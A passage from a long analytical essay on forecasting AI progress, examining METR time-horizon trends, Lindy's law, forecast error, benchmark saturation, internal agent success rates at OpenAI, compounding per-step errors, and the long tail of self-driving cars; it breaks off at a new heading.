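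Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed the curve's 3.5-hour ceiling. Anthropic released it five days after the last model in the preprint's data, and it scored 289 minutes on the same older tasks. That result didn't refute the curve by itself, because the interval around it included 3.5 hours. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours on the new tasks, more than three times the ceiling, and its result on the private tasks alone was still twice the ceiling.

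The two-part model is harder to reject because its forecasts are very similar to those of METR's exponential until July 2026. A result from February can't show which is right.

### "All exponentials eventually become sigmoids"

The blogger Scott Alexander answered the preprint in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve). He accepts that no exponential lasts forever, but objects that people keep announcing the end at whatever moment they happen to be looking. The United Nations repeatedly forecast that falling birth rates would soon level off, but they kept falling. The International Energy Agency repeatedly forecast in its *World Energy Outlook* that growth in solar installations would stall, but it continued. Alexander ranks Ge and colleagues first in his "Hall of Fame" of such mistakes.

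A list of failed predictions doesn't show how often such predictions fail. Alexander himself gives an example of a trend that stopped. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, then stayed at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. His better argument is that anyone who predicts a plateau should say what will cause it and when, just as an engineer could have worked out the top speed of a ramjet.

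For people who have no such explanation, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If you come across it at a random point in its life, you are as likely to be in the first half as in the second. In its simplest form, the rule gives this formula for a trend that has lasted a years:

chance of lasting at least r more years = a / (a + r)

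Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so a is 7. The chance that the trend lasts at least another seven years is 7/14, or 50%. The chance that it lasts at least another two is 7/9, so the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%, which is the figure Alexander gives.

The arithmetic is right if "about as long again" refers to the median. Alexander also writes that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years, but under this formula the average is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. If a distribution from the same family had an average of seven more years, the trend would have a 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, chance of ending within two years.

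The choice of starting date matters just as much. As Alexander himself states the rule, the starting date should be when the trend last changed shape, and there is good evidence that AI progress changed pace in 2024.

### A straight line that was too low

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises roughly in a straight line, which is compatible with METR's exponential because the two scales are related by a logarithm. Ho and colleagues convert their original version of the score, C, into a horizon with this formula:

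time horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58) minutes

Adding the same amount to C each year therefore multiplies the horizon by the same factor each year. The best models gain an estimated 0.55 units of C a year, which multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, so it doubles roughly every four months.

This trend has also changed, but by speeding up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, after which the best score grew about 90% faster than in the previous two years. It also reports that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024.

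In April 2024 the best model in Epoch AI's table was a version of GPT-4 Turbo, with a score of 127. By November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154, a gain of 27 points. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have expected a gain of about 14 points, to 141. That forecast would have been about 13 points too low, which is more than half the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The old pace is uncertain because the early scores are imprecise. Epoch AI's interval for the original GPT-4 runs from 115 to 133. But the acceleration appears in both series and coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. The forecaster's line underestimated progress, whereas the usual warning about extrapolation is that it will overestimate it.

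If we date the trend from April 2024, it was two years old in the spring of 2026. By Lindy's law, the chance of another change within two years, in either direction, was then 2/4, or 50%, instead of 22%. The online post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

### How fast forecasts get worse

Lindy's law concerns when a trend will change. But a forecast gets less accurate with distance even if the trend stays the same. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out how much less in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), a study of how the costs of many technologies have changed over time. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount each year, plus a random shock. The simplest version gives:

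variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is how many years ahead the forecast extends, and m is how many years of past data it is based on.

The formula has two terms because the forecast has two sources of error. The first is future shocks, which add up to a variance of K² × τ over τ years. The second is the forecaster's estimate of the yearly change, which has a variance of K²/m because it is based on only m past shocks. The error in that estimate repeats every year, so after τ years it is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large.

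In this example, the quantity is METR's time horizon and K is half a doubling, a value chosen only for illustration. The table gives the typical error as a factor, so "2.1" means that the forecast would typically be too high or too low by a factor of about 2.1.

| Years ahead | Six years of data | Two years of data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 5.5 |

The amount of data hardly affects the error of a forecast one year ahead. At long range, the error grows quickly when there is little data, because a wrong slope takes the forecast further off with each year.

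Farmer and Lafond tested their method by making forecasts from the data available at various past dates and comparing them with what happened. The method works well for technologies with a steady underlying trend, but more data help only if the trend was the same throughout. Someone forecasting AI in 2026 can use seven years of data that include a change of pace, or about two years of data from after the change. METR's doubling time is 197 days with the longer period and 89 days with the shorter one. No formula can determine which is better, because that depends on whether the faster pace will last.

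Published forecasts differ widely. Ho and colleagues extended their trend to October 2028 and got a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. METR's long-run line gives about 67 hours for the same month. Even if a week means only 40 working hours, the first forecast is ten times the second. Kwa and colleagues' 80% interval for when AI will reach one-month tasks spans about two years, but they say it leaves out most of their uncertainty, which comes from possible changes to the trend and the difference between their tasks and real ones.

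### Forecasting by eye

Many people form expectations about AI without fitting a curve, and psychologists have found that people are bad at judging exponential growth intuitively. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the first few values of a growing series, such as a pollution index of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked for the value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is around 22,000. It wasn't unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help.

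*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI and warns that society may underestimate how quickly it will advance. This may well explain why language models surprised some people. METR's time horizon rose from a few minutes in 2023 to several hours in 2025, and a forecast of linear growth would have been far too low.

However, the experiment can't show that AI will keep growing exponentially. The researchers counted low guesses as wrong because they had defined the right answer as a continuation of the series. Outside the laboratory, many series that start this way level off, as epidemics and iPod storage did, so guessing low is sometimes sensible.

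People who know about the bias can also overcorrect. O'Neill and colleagues conclude from a doubling time of seven months that AI will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. The length of the tasks AI can do would grow 1,000-fold, but it is far from clear that a system that can do a 1,000-hour task is 1,000 times as capable as one that can do a one-hour task. By that measure, a builder who can put up a house in 1,000 hours would be 1,000 times as capable as one who can hang a door in an hour.

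## Test scores and real work

METR's trend line covers tasks that METR chose because it could measure them. For several reasons, the trend could continue for years without AI systems improving as much at everyday work. Since September 2026, data from inside AI companies have given a rough idea of how large the difference is between gains in test scores and gains in real work.

### Tasks that a program can mark

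To collect thousands of results cheaply, researchers need tasks that a program can mark. Suppose a hotel chain's booking software charges some guests twice. Fixing this makes a good benchmark task if someone has written a test that fails until the fault is gone. The same programmer might spend the rest of the week finding out why guests abandon the booking page, which would make a poor benchmark task because several answers could be reasonable and nobody may know for months which was right.

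Real tasks also tend to depend on other tasks and other people, and their goals can change halfway through, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of similar limits: a program does all the scoring, the AI never has to cooperate or compete with anyone, and few tasks limit its resources or penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the graph reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace office workers. That seems too strong, since some office work is also well defined, but forecasts about the rest need other evidence.

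Automated tests can also pass work that a colleague would reject. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives an AI model a reported fault in a piece of open-source software and runs the project's tests on the repair. METR asked people who maintain such projects about repairs that had passed. They rejected about half, for reasons such as poor code quality and ignoring the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). A human programmer could usually revise a rejected repair, so the rejections don't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable ones. But when a model scores 60%, a project might use far fewer than 60% of its repairs without changes.

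A gap like this doesn't necessarily ruin a forecast. If useful work lags behind the test by a constant factor, the line on a logarithmic chart moves down but keeps its slope, and every milestone arrives late by the same number of months. If the factor grows, the line is also less steep, and the delay increases with each milestone.

Training methods could make the factor grow. Much recent progress in programming and maths has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. So models may improve fastest at the kind of task that benchmarks contain.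 Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, after examining Anthropic's internal data, warned that the index Anthropic uses to track its models may exaggerate their real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

METR has begun testing work that requires judgment. Its report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) covers abilities that matter for AI research. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

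Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Judgment also seems to be improving, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

### When the test runs out

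A benchmark can track progress only while some of its tasks are too hard for the best models. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that we can't forecast scores for the models of 2035, because nobody has built tests hard enough for them.

By February 2026, METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the best models. Lee reports that METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had too few failures to determine the limit of its ability. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of the previous few months might be real or a statistical artefact.

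By April the longest horizon was about 17 hours, and METR said it could no longer measure horizons accurately with its existing methods. Ethan Mollick writes in One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* that "the benchmark ran out". In May 2026, the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Anthropic's Mythos model had "broken" METR's graph, and the psychologist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was true only at a 50% success rate. Marcus argued that the tasks still left plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%.

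METR has since added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, with horizons doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Mollick mentions other studies that suggest horizons of 17 weeks or more. The best models clearly have long horizons on tasks of this kind, but these estimates are too far apart to be a good starting point for a forecast.

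Faulty questions are a separate problem. In 2024, OpenAI asked professional programmers to review 1,699 SWE-bench problems and discarded 68% of them. Many descriptions left out something the tests required, and many tests rejected valid fixes.

Such faults can make scores level off even if AI keeps improving. If the tests reject every valid repair for a tenth of the problems, even a perfect programmer will score only 90%, and scores will flatten as they approach that level. A forecaster who fits an S-curve to those scores will mistake the test's limit for a limit of the technology. Leaked answers lead forecasters to overestimate progress instead, because a model trained on the official repairs can pass without being able to fix a new bug.

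### From training loss to ability

Some quantities in AI follow reliable curves, including a language model's loss. During training, the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the piece that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted this formula:

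loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of text in the training data. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, because nobody could predict every word that people write. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow.

For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion pieces of text, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Making both numbers ten times larger takes about 100 times as much computing power and reduces the loss to 1.81. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next piece of text then rises from about 14% to 16%.

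That forecast is precise, but nobody could deduce from it whether the larger model will be able to run a hotel's front desk. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page by If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book about the dangers of AI, makes this objection using perplexity, another way of expressing the loss. People can extend the trend line for perplexity, but they can't tell how much skill at chess a given level will bring until they train the model and find out.

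One reason is that the loss averages over all kinds of text, and a particular skill may affect only a tiny part of that text. The way researchers score a test matters too. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) explains the effect of scoring on multiple-choice tests.

Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to the right answer and 35% to a wrong one, so it picks the wrong one. A larger model might assign them 40% and 45%. It has improved by the measure used in training but still gets the question wrong. If it had assigned them 32% and 31%, it would have improved less but answered correctly. To predict the test score, a forecaster also needs to know how the probabilities of the wrong answers change, and those are harder to predict.

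Using much smaller training runs, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's loss and its success rate on a set of programming problems. But GPT-4 reversed the trend on another test, where larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) looked at existing data on many tasks and found predictable improvement in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the experiment could also change the pattern completely. An average over many tasks, such as Epoch AI's ECI, is steadier because some of the surprises cancel out, but that doesn't help predict when AI will manage a particular job.

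### Tasks with a score of zero

If every system fails every question on a test, there is no trend to extrapolate, and we can tell very little from the scores about how far away success is. Under the formula behind Epoch AI's capability scores, if a test has a slope of 3, a model 2 units below the test's difficulty should get 0.25% of the questions right, and a model 4 units below should get 0.0006%. On a test with 100 questions, both will most likely score zero. At the recent pace of 0.55 units a year, developers would get from the first model to a score of 50% in under four years, but would need over seven years from the second.

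Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI in March 2025, argued that forecasters who rely on extrapolation underestimate AI because they tend to picture future AI as a better version of what they already have. He accepted that extrapolation is often the better method for tasks that AI can already do at some basic level. He reprinted a 2016 table by the computer scientist Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. It didn't mention answering questions, programming or maths, which became some of the main uses of AI within a decade.

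Erdil mainly criticized the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started from an estimate that large language models (LLMs) could affect 20% of tasks, weighted by wages. He assumed that automating 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks, would be profitable and would cut the total cost of each by about 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives about 0.7%. Erdil considered this reasonable for "LLMs, but better". But the estimate included no gains at any point in the decade from tasks that AI couldn't yet do.

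For such tasks, Erdil preferred to start from the human brain, which proves that a physical system can do them. He thought developers already had enough computing power and, for most tasks, enough data to match what a person uses in a lifetime, but they lacked a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution can't have used more than about 10^45 calculations to find one, and he estimated that AI work had so far used between 10^26 and 10^30 in total.

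He then assumed that each of the 15 tenfold increases from 10^30 to 10^45 was equally likely to be the one that succeeds. He expected three of them by 2030, which gives a chance of 3/15, or 20%. He halved this to allow for errors in the model, then said the true probability should be significantly higher than 10%, because developers can save computing power in ways that weren't available to evolution.

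The result depends mostly on the assumption that every step is equally likely, and there is little evidence for that. Still, the calculation shows that a forecaster can have reason to expect an ability even without a trend to extend. This matters because scores can rise quickly from near zero, as on ARC-AGI-3, where the best score went from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% six months later. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new memories, and we can't use Erdil's argument to predict which zero scores will rise next.

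### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared projected time horizons with data from AI companies. He defined the time horizon as the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time.

He used the rule of thumb that five more points on the ECI double the 80% horizon to project the horizon of a model that METR hasn't measured. The projected horizons were about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI. His figures for real research tasks were about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, so the projections were 41 and 33 times as long. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, was too high by a factor of more than 100.

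The real tasks were ones the companies' own researchers had given to AI agents. OpenAI estimated how long each would have taken a person and how often the agent finished without help. For its first report, in September, it sorted the agents' activity into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating results, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Google published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, but for only one period. METR's tasks, by contrast, come with clear instructions, and METR timed people on many of them.

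OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original collection. According to Newsroom America, people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

Part of the gap exists because the two measures use different people's times. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam says that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If a job takes METR's programmer five hours and an OpenAI researcher 30 minutes, an AI that can do it has a horizon of five hours by one measure and 30 minutes by the other. Adjusting for a full factor of ten would still leave gaps of about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google.

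Failures that have little to do with ability could explain some of the rest. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours and an 80% horizon of two, but 15% of tasks of every length then fail regardless of its ability, because the instructions are ambiguous or a tool breaks. The model would have to succeed at 94% of the other tasks to reach 80% overall, and on METR's curve it could do that only for tasks of up to 30 minutes. If 20% of tasks failed for such reasons, it would have no 80% horizon. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this problem and says his overall conclusions hardly change.

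Clearer instructions or better tools could remove some failures without a better model. Those failures still affect users, but someone forecasting the abilities of AI needs to separate them from the rest.

### Is the gap growing?

A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 25 points on the ECI. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year by Epoch AI's count and 16.4 by OpenAI's, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At 14 points a year, a gain of 25 takes a little under two years, so if the gap stayed the same size, forecasts based on METR's chart would come true in real research that much later than predicted.

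Naam thinks the gap is growing. He reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend would predict.

The success rates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allow a rough check. From March to October, success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, and success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Assume that the tasks in each group take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric middle of each range. METR's curve, drawn through the two success rates for each month, then gives these horizons:

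| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

If the ECI rose by 14 points a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 3.1 in seven months. OpenAI's 50% horizon grew almost as fast as this forecast, while its 80% horizon barely grew, so Naam's conclusion depends heavily on his choice of 80%.

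That choice is sensible because, as Marcus says, a 50% success rate doesn't measure reliability, and many employers would want better. But the 80% horizons in the table lie far outside the range of the success rates behind them, so small errors in those rates can change the horizons a lot. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would hardly change. The 16 minutes matches Naam's figure partly by coincidence, since he had adjusted his upwards.

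OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The success rates understate how much the agents have improved if researchers now delegate harder tasks, and overstate it if they have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at. METR's collection doesn't have this problem when every model attempts the same tasks, but its tasks are unlike real work.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) argues that most forecasts of the previous 18 months, including his own, were too slow. Naam criticizes a chart by Todd that puts the horizon of the best models at 30 to 40 hours. Both could be right to the extent that the forecasts Todd reviewed were about test scores, because AI can beat expectations on benchmarks and still do less well at real work than its scores seem to imply.

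### What agents do well inside OpenAI

OpenAI's figures vary widely by type of work. This table combines OpenAI's summary with further figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian article. Some categories are broad and may overlap.

| Kind of work | Completed without help |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
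| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models for users | 25% |

Writing code for running models has the lowest success rate in these results, although a program can check much of that code, and communication has a much higher one. The results therefore don't fit a division in which AI is good at code and bad at everything else. Tasks may be longer in some categories than in others, which would affect the comparison. An adequate summary may also be easier to accept than code that has to work with a large existing system.

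Researchers value the agents despite their low success rates. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day at list prices. Researchers in a survey said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep their agents for three months. An agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of work if its results take only a few minutes to check. But checking is sometimes the hard part, because work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct, according to TechRadar.

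### Paying for a one per cent gain

Researchers have few good measurements of how well AI does ordinary jobs. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes some odd experiments that try to provide them, including a café and a shop with AI managers and an "AI Village" that organizes live events. It also ranks the difference between clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

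METR has tried a more precise comparison, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. People and AI systems work on the same real project, the NanoGPT speedrun, and METR measures what each improvement costs. In the speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps.

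METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each step. Both methods suggested about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, the work costs about $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

Six AI models then started from the record of March 2026, each with up to $10,000 per attempt to spend on computing and running costs. Careful checking showed that the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 achieved a real gain of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. By METR's estimate of human costs, $10,000 of human work would produce a gain of about 4%.

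METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people and an AI system get equal value. The AI is the better buy only below that budget. The six models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, but all the estimates are rough because the cost of human work is very uncertain.

The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI systems' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many weren't very original. Models released since then, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, may do better.

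A program can easily check training speed, so this project is closer to a benchmark than most work is. The models still did worse than people at the larger budgets, on a problem where the easy improvements had already been made. A lack of automatic marking therefore can't fully explain why AI does worse at real work than its test scores suggest.

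## Rare cases and long chains of steps

Real work also requires more things to go right in a row than most tests do. Suppose an AI agent handles a hotel's bookings overnight, which takes 100 steps, such as reading an email, finding a free room and charging a card. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake spoils the night's work, the chance of a successful night is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%.

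In a ten-step demonstration, the first agent would make no mistakes 90% of the time and the second 99%, so the hotel manager would struggle to tell them apart. In nightly use, the first would spoil most nights, and even the second would spoil about three a month.

### A half-life for AI agents

The philosopher Toby Ord applied this idea to METR's time horizons in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, measured in human working time:

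chance of success = 0.5^(t / h)

As in METR's curve, t is the task's length and h is the 50% horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive atom, because the chance of failing in the next minute doesn't depend on how far the agent has got. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

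The model also predicts how much shorter the horizon gets when users need more reliability. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on one stretch of work succeeds 0.8³, or 51%, of the time on three such stretches in a row. So the 80% horizon should be about a third (0.322) of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about 1/70 of the 50% horizon. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. If they double every four months, the delay is about two years.

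Measured 80% horizons are usually less than a third as long as 50% horizons. Kwa and colleagues found that they were four to six times shorter. On METR's older tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to a METR statement reposted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. Ord's model would have predicted an 80% horizon of 93 minutes.

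GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier model, had an 80% horizon of 32 minutes. So METR's usual chart showed a big jump when Opus 4.5 arrived, but someone who needed an 80% success rate would have seen no progress.

Some of this gap may be noise. The interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. If the true value were at the bottom of that range, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon, a ratio similar to other models'. Commenters on the forum LessWrong also pointed out that Opus 4.5 had solved about half of the tasks lasting 4–16 hours but only a quarter of those lasting 2–4 hours, which were mostly about cybersecurity. A task's subject therefore mattered as well as its length.

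The 80% horizon soon rose above half an hour. On the version of METR's chart that Naam reproduces, Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026.

Horizons at much higher success rates are harder to estimate. Starting from the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5, Ord's model gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes. The type of curve METR uses, drawn through both measured horizons, gives about seven seconds. Kwa and colleagues wrote that they had too few tasks to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence, so nobody can use their data to choose between these figures.

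### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

Ord changed his mind about the constant failure rate after seeing a reanalysis by Hamilton (2026), who fitted a slightly more flexible curve to METR's data:

chance of success = 0.5^((t / h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's original model. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model he tested. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord puts most of them at around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people.

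This table shows what these values would mean for three workers who each have a 50% chance of finishing a one-day job.

| Failure rate | A tenth of a day | Two days | Ten days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant (k = 1) | 93% | 25% | 0.1% |
| Falling, as estimated for AI (k = 0.6) | 84% | 35% | 6% |
| Falling faster, as estimated for people (k = 0.37) | 74% | 41% | 20% |

If the estimates are right, people do better on long jobs than an AI system with the same 50% horizon, and worse on short ones. Hamilton suggests that people may be better at correcting their errors. He also found that METR's curve fits the data about as well as his own, although the two curves differ greatly at very high success rates.

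But average success rates can also decline slowly because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent's failure rate stays constant throughout each task, but half the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success per hour, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks. It completes 81% of the easy two-hour tasks and 1% of the hard ones, an average of 41%, rather than the 25% that Ord's original model predicts. Someone who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works through a task.

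In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves a general version of this point and proposes getting round it by running the same task more than once. In the example, the chance that two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed is 41%, the same as the chance that one attempt at a two-hour task succeeds. The chance of two successes would be lower than the chance of succeeding at the two-hour task if the failure rate fell during a task, and higher if it rose.

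In METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no model whose failure rate clearly fell. For five leading models in METR's older data, the rate seemed to rise, but in the newer data, whether it seems to rise depends on how METR obtained the human times. The method also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that goes on for twice as long, which nobody can check with METR's data.

### Small gains and much longer tasks

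So far, the arithmetic of long chains has looked like bad news for AI, but it can also support optimism about progress. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how many steps a model can complete before its chance of a perfect record drops to 50%:

number of steps = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time can complete 69 steps, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time can complete 693. On a benchmark of single steps, this gain of less than one percentage point looks like stagnation, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. Roughly halving the error rate per step is enough to double the length of task a model can complete. METR's exponential trend is therefore compatible with nearly flat scores on short tasks.

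The formula assumes that the error rate stays the same throughout a task. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with an exercise that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models had almost perfect accuracy on the first turn, but even the best in this experiment had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

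The error rate per turn rose as the exercise continued. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more mistakes a model made afterwards. Larger models had the same problem. This fits the way language models learn to continue text, since a page of wrong sums is most likely to be followed by another wrong sum.

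Models that reason at length before answering didn't have this problem, and they could also complete far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432. This is good evidence that developers can greatly reduce some failures on long tasks, although adding numbers from a list is much simpler than running a hotel's bookings.

Catching mistakes can help as much as avoiding them. If the agent with 99% accuracy notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, only 0.1% of its steps leave a lasting mistake, and its chance of getting through the night without one rises from 37% to about 90%. This only works for mistakes that can be reversed. An agent can usually refund a card it has charged twice, but a self-driving car can't undo a collision with a cyclist.

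### Ninety-eight per cent of the way across America

Self-driving cars worked in demonstrations long before they could drive without supervision. In 1987 a van built by Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich drove itself along an empty stretch of autobahn at up to 96 km/h. In 1995 a car from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98% of a journey of about 2,800 miles across the United States, while the researchers on board worked the accelerator and brakes. By August 2012, Google's cars had driven themselves 300,000 miles without an accident, with people ready to take over. A month later Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, said ordinary people would be able to use such cars within five years.

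Many companies set target dates around 2020 for self-driving cars. Nissan promised in 2013 to have them ready by 2020. In 2018 Waymo, which had grown out of Google's project, planned to add up to 20,000 cars over two years, enough for a million trips a day. Elon Musk predicted in April 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. The public got only one service that year, run by Waymo in the suburbs of Phoenix, and it opened to everyone there in October.

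By 1995 a car had steered itself for 98% of a journey, but far more than 2% of the work on self-driving remained, because the easy miles came first. Most of the difficulty was in what engineers call the long tail, the huge number of situations that are each very rare but together come up quite often, such as a mattress falling off a lorry or a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

Suppose a car fails in 10 situations that each come up once every 1,000 miles, 1,000 that each come up once every million miles, and 100,000 that each come up once every billion miles. Whenever the car meets one of these situations, its engineers permanently fix that problem.

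| Miles of testing | Miles between failures |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 90 |
| 10,000 | 900 |
| 10 million | 10,000 |

The first tenfold improvement takes 10,000 miles, and the second takes 10 million. Removing most of the remaining failures this way would take billions. A forecast that extended the early progress in a straight line would be far too optimistic.

The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because engineers can simulate rare situations, and a network that has learned to avoid fallen mattresses may also avoid fallen sofas. But a human driver who has never seen a sofa on the road knows to go round it. A car with that kind of general understanding would face a much shorter tail of rare cases. Without it, the cars keep meeting situations unlike their training data, which is another case of distribution shift.

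One such situation contributed to the end of Cruise, a driverless car company owned by General Motors. In 2023, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a driverless Cruise car then dragged her for several metres. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, adds that Cruise had not been entirely open about its safety problems. General Motors suspended the service that year and closed it in December 2024.

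### 275 million miles

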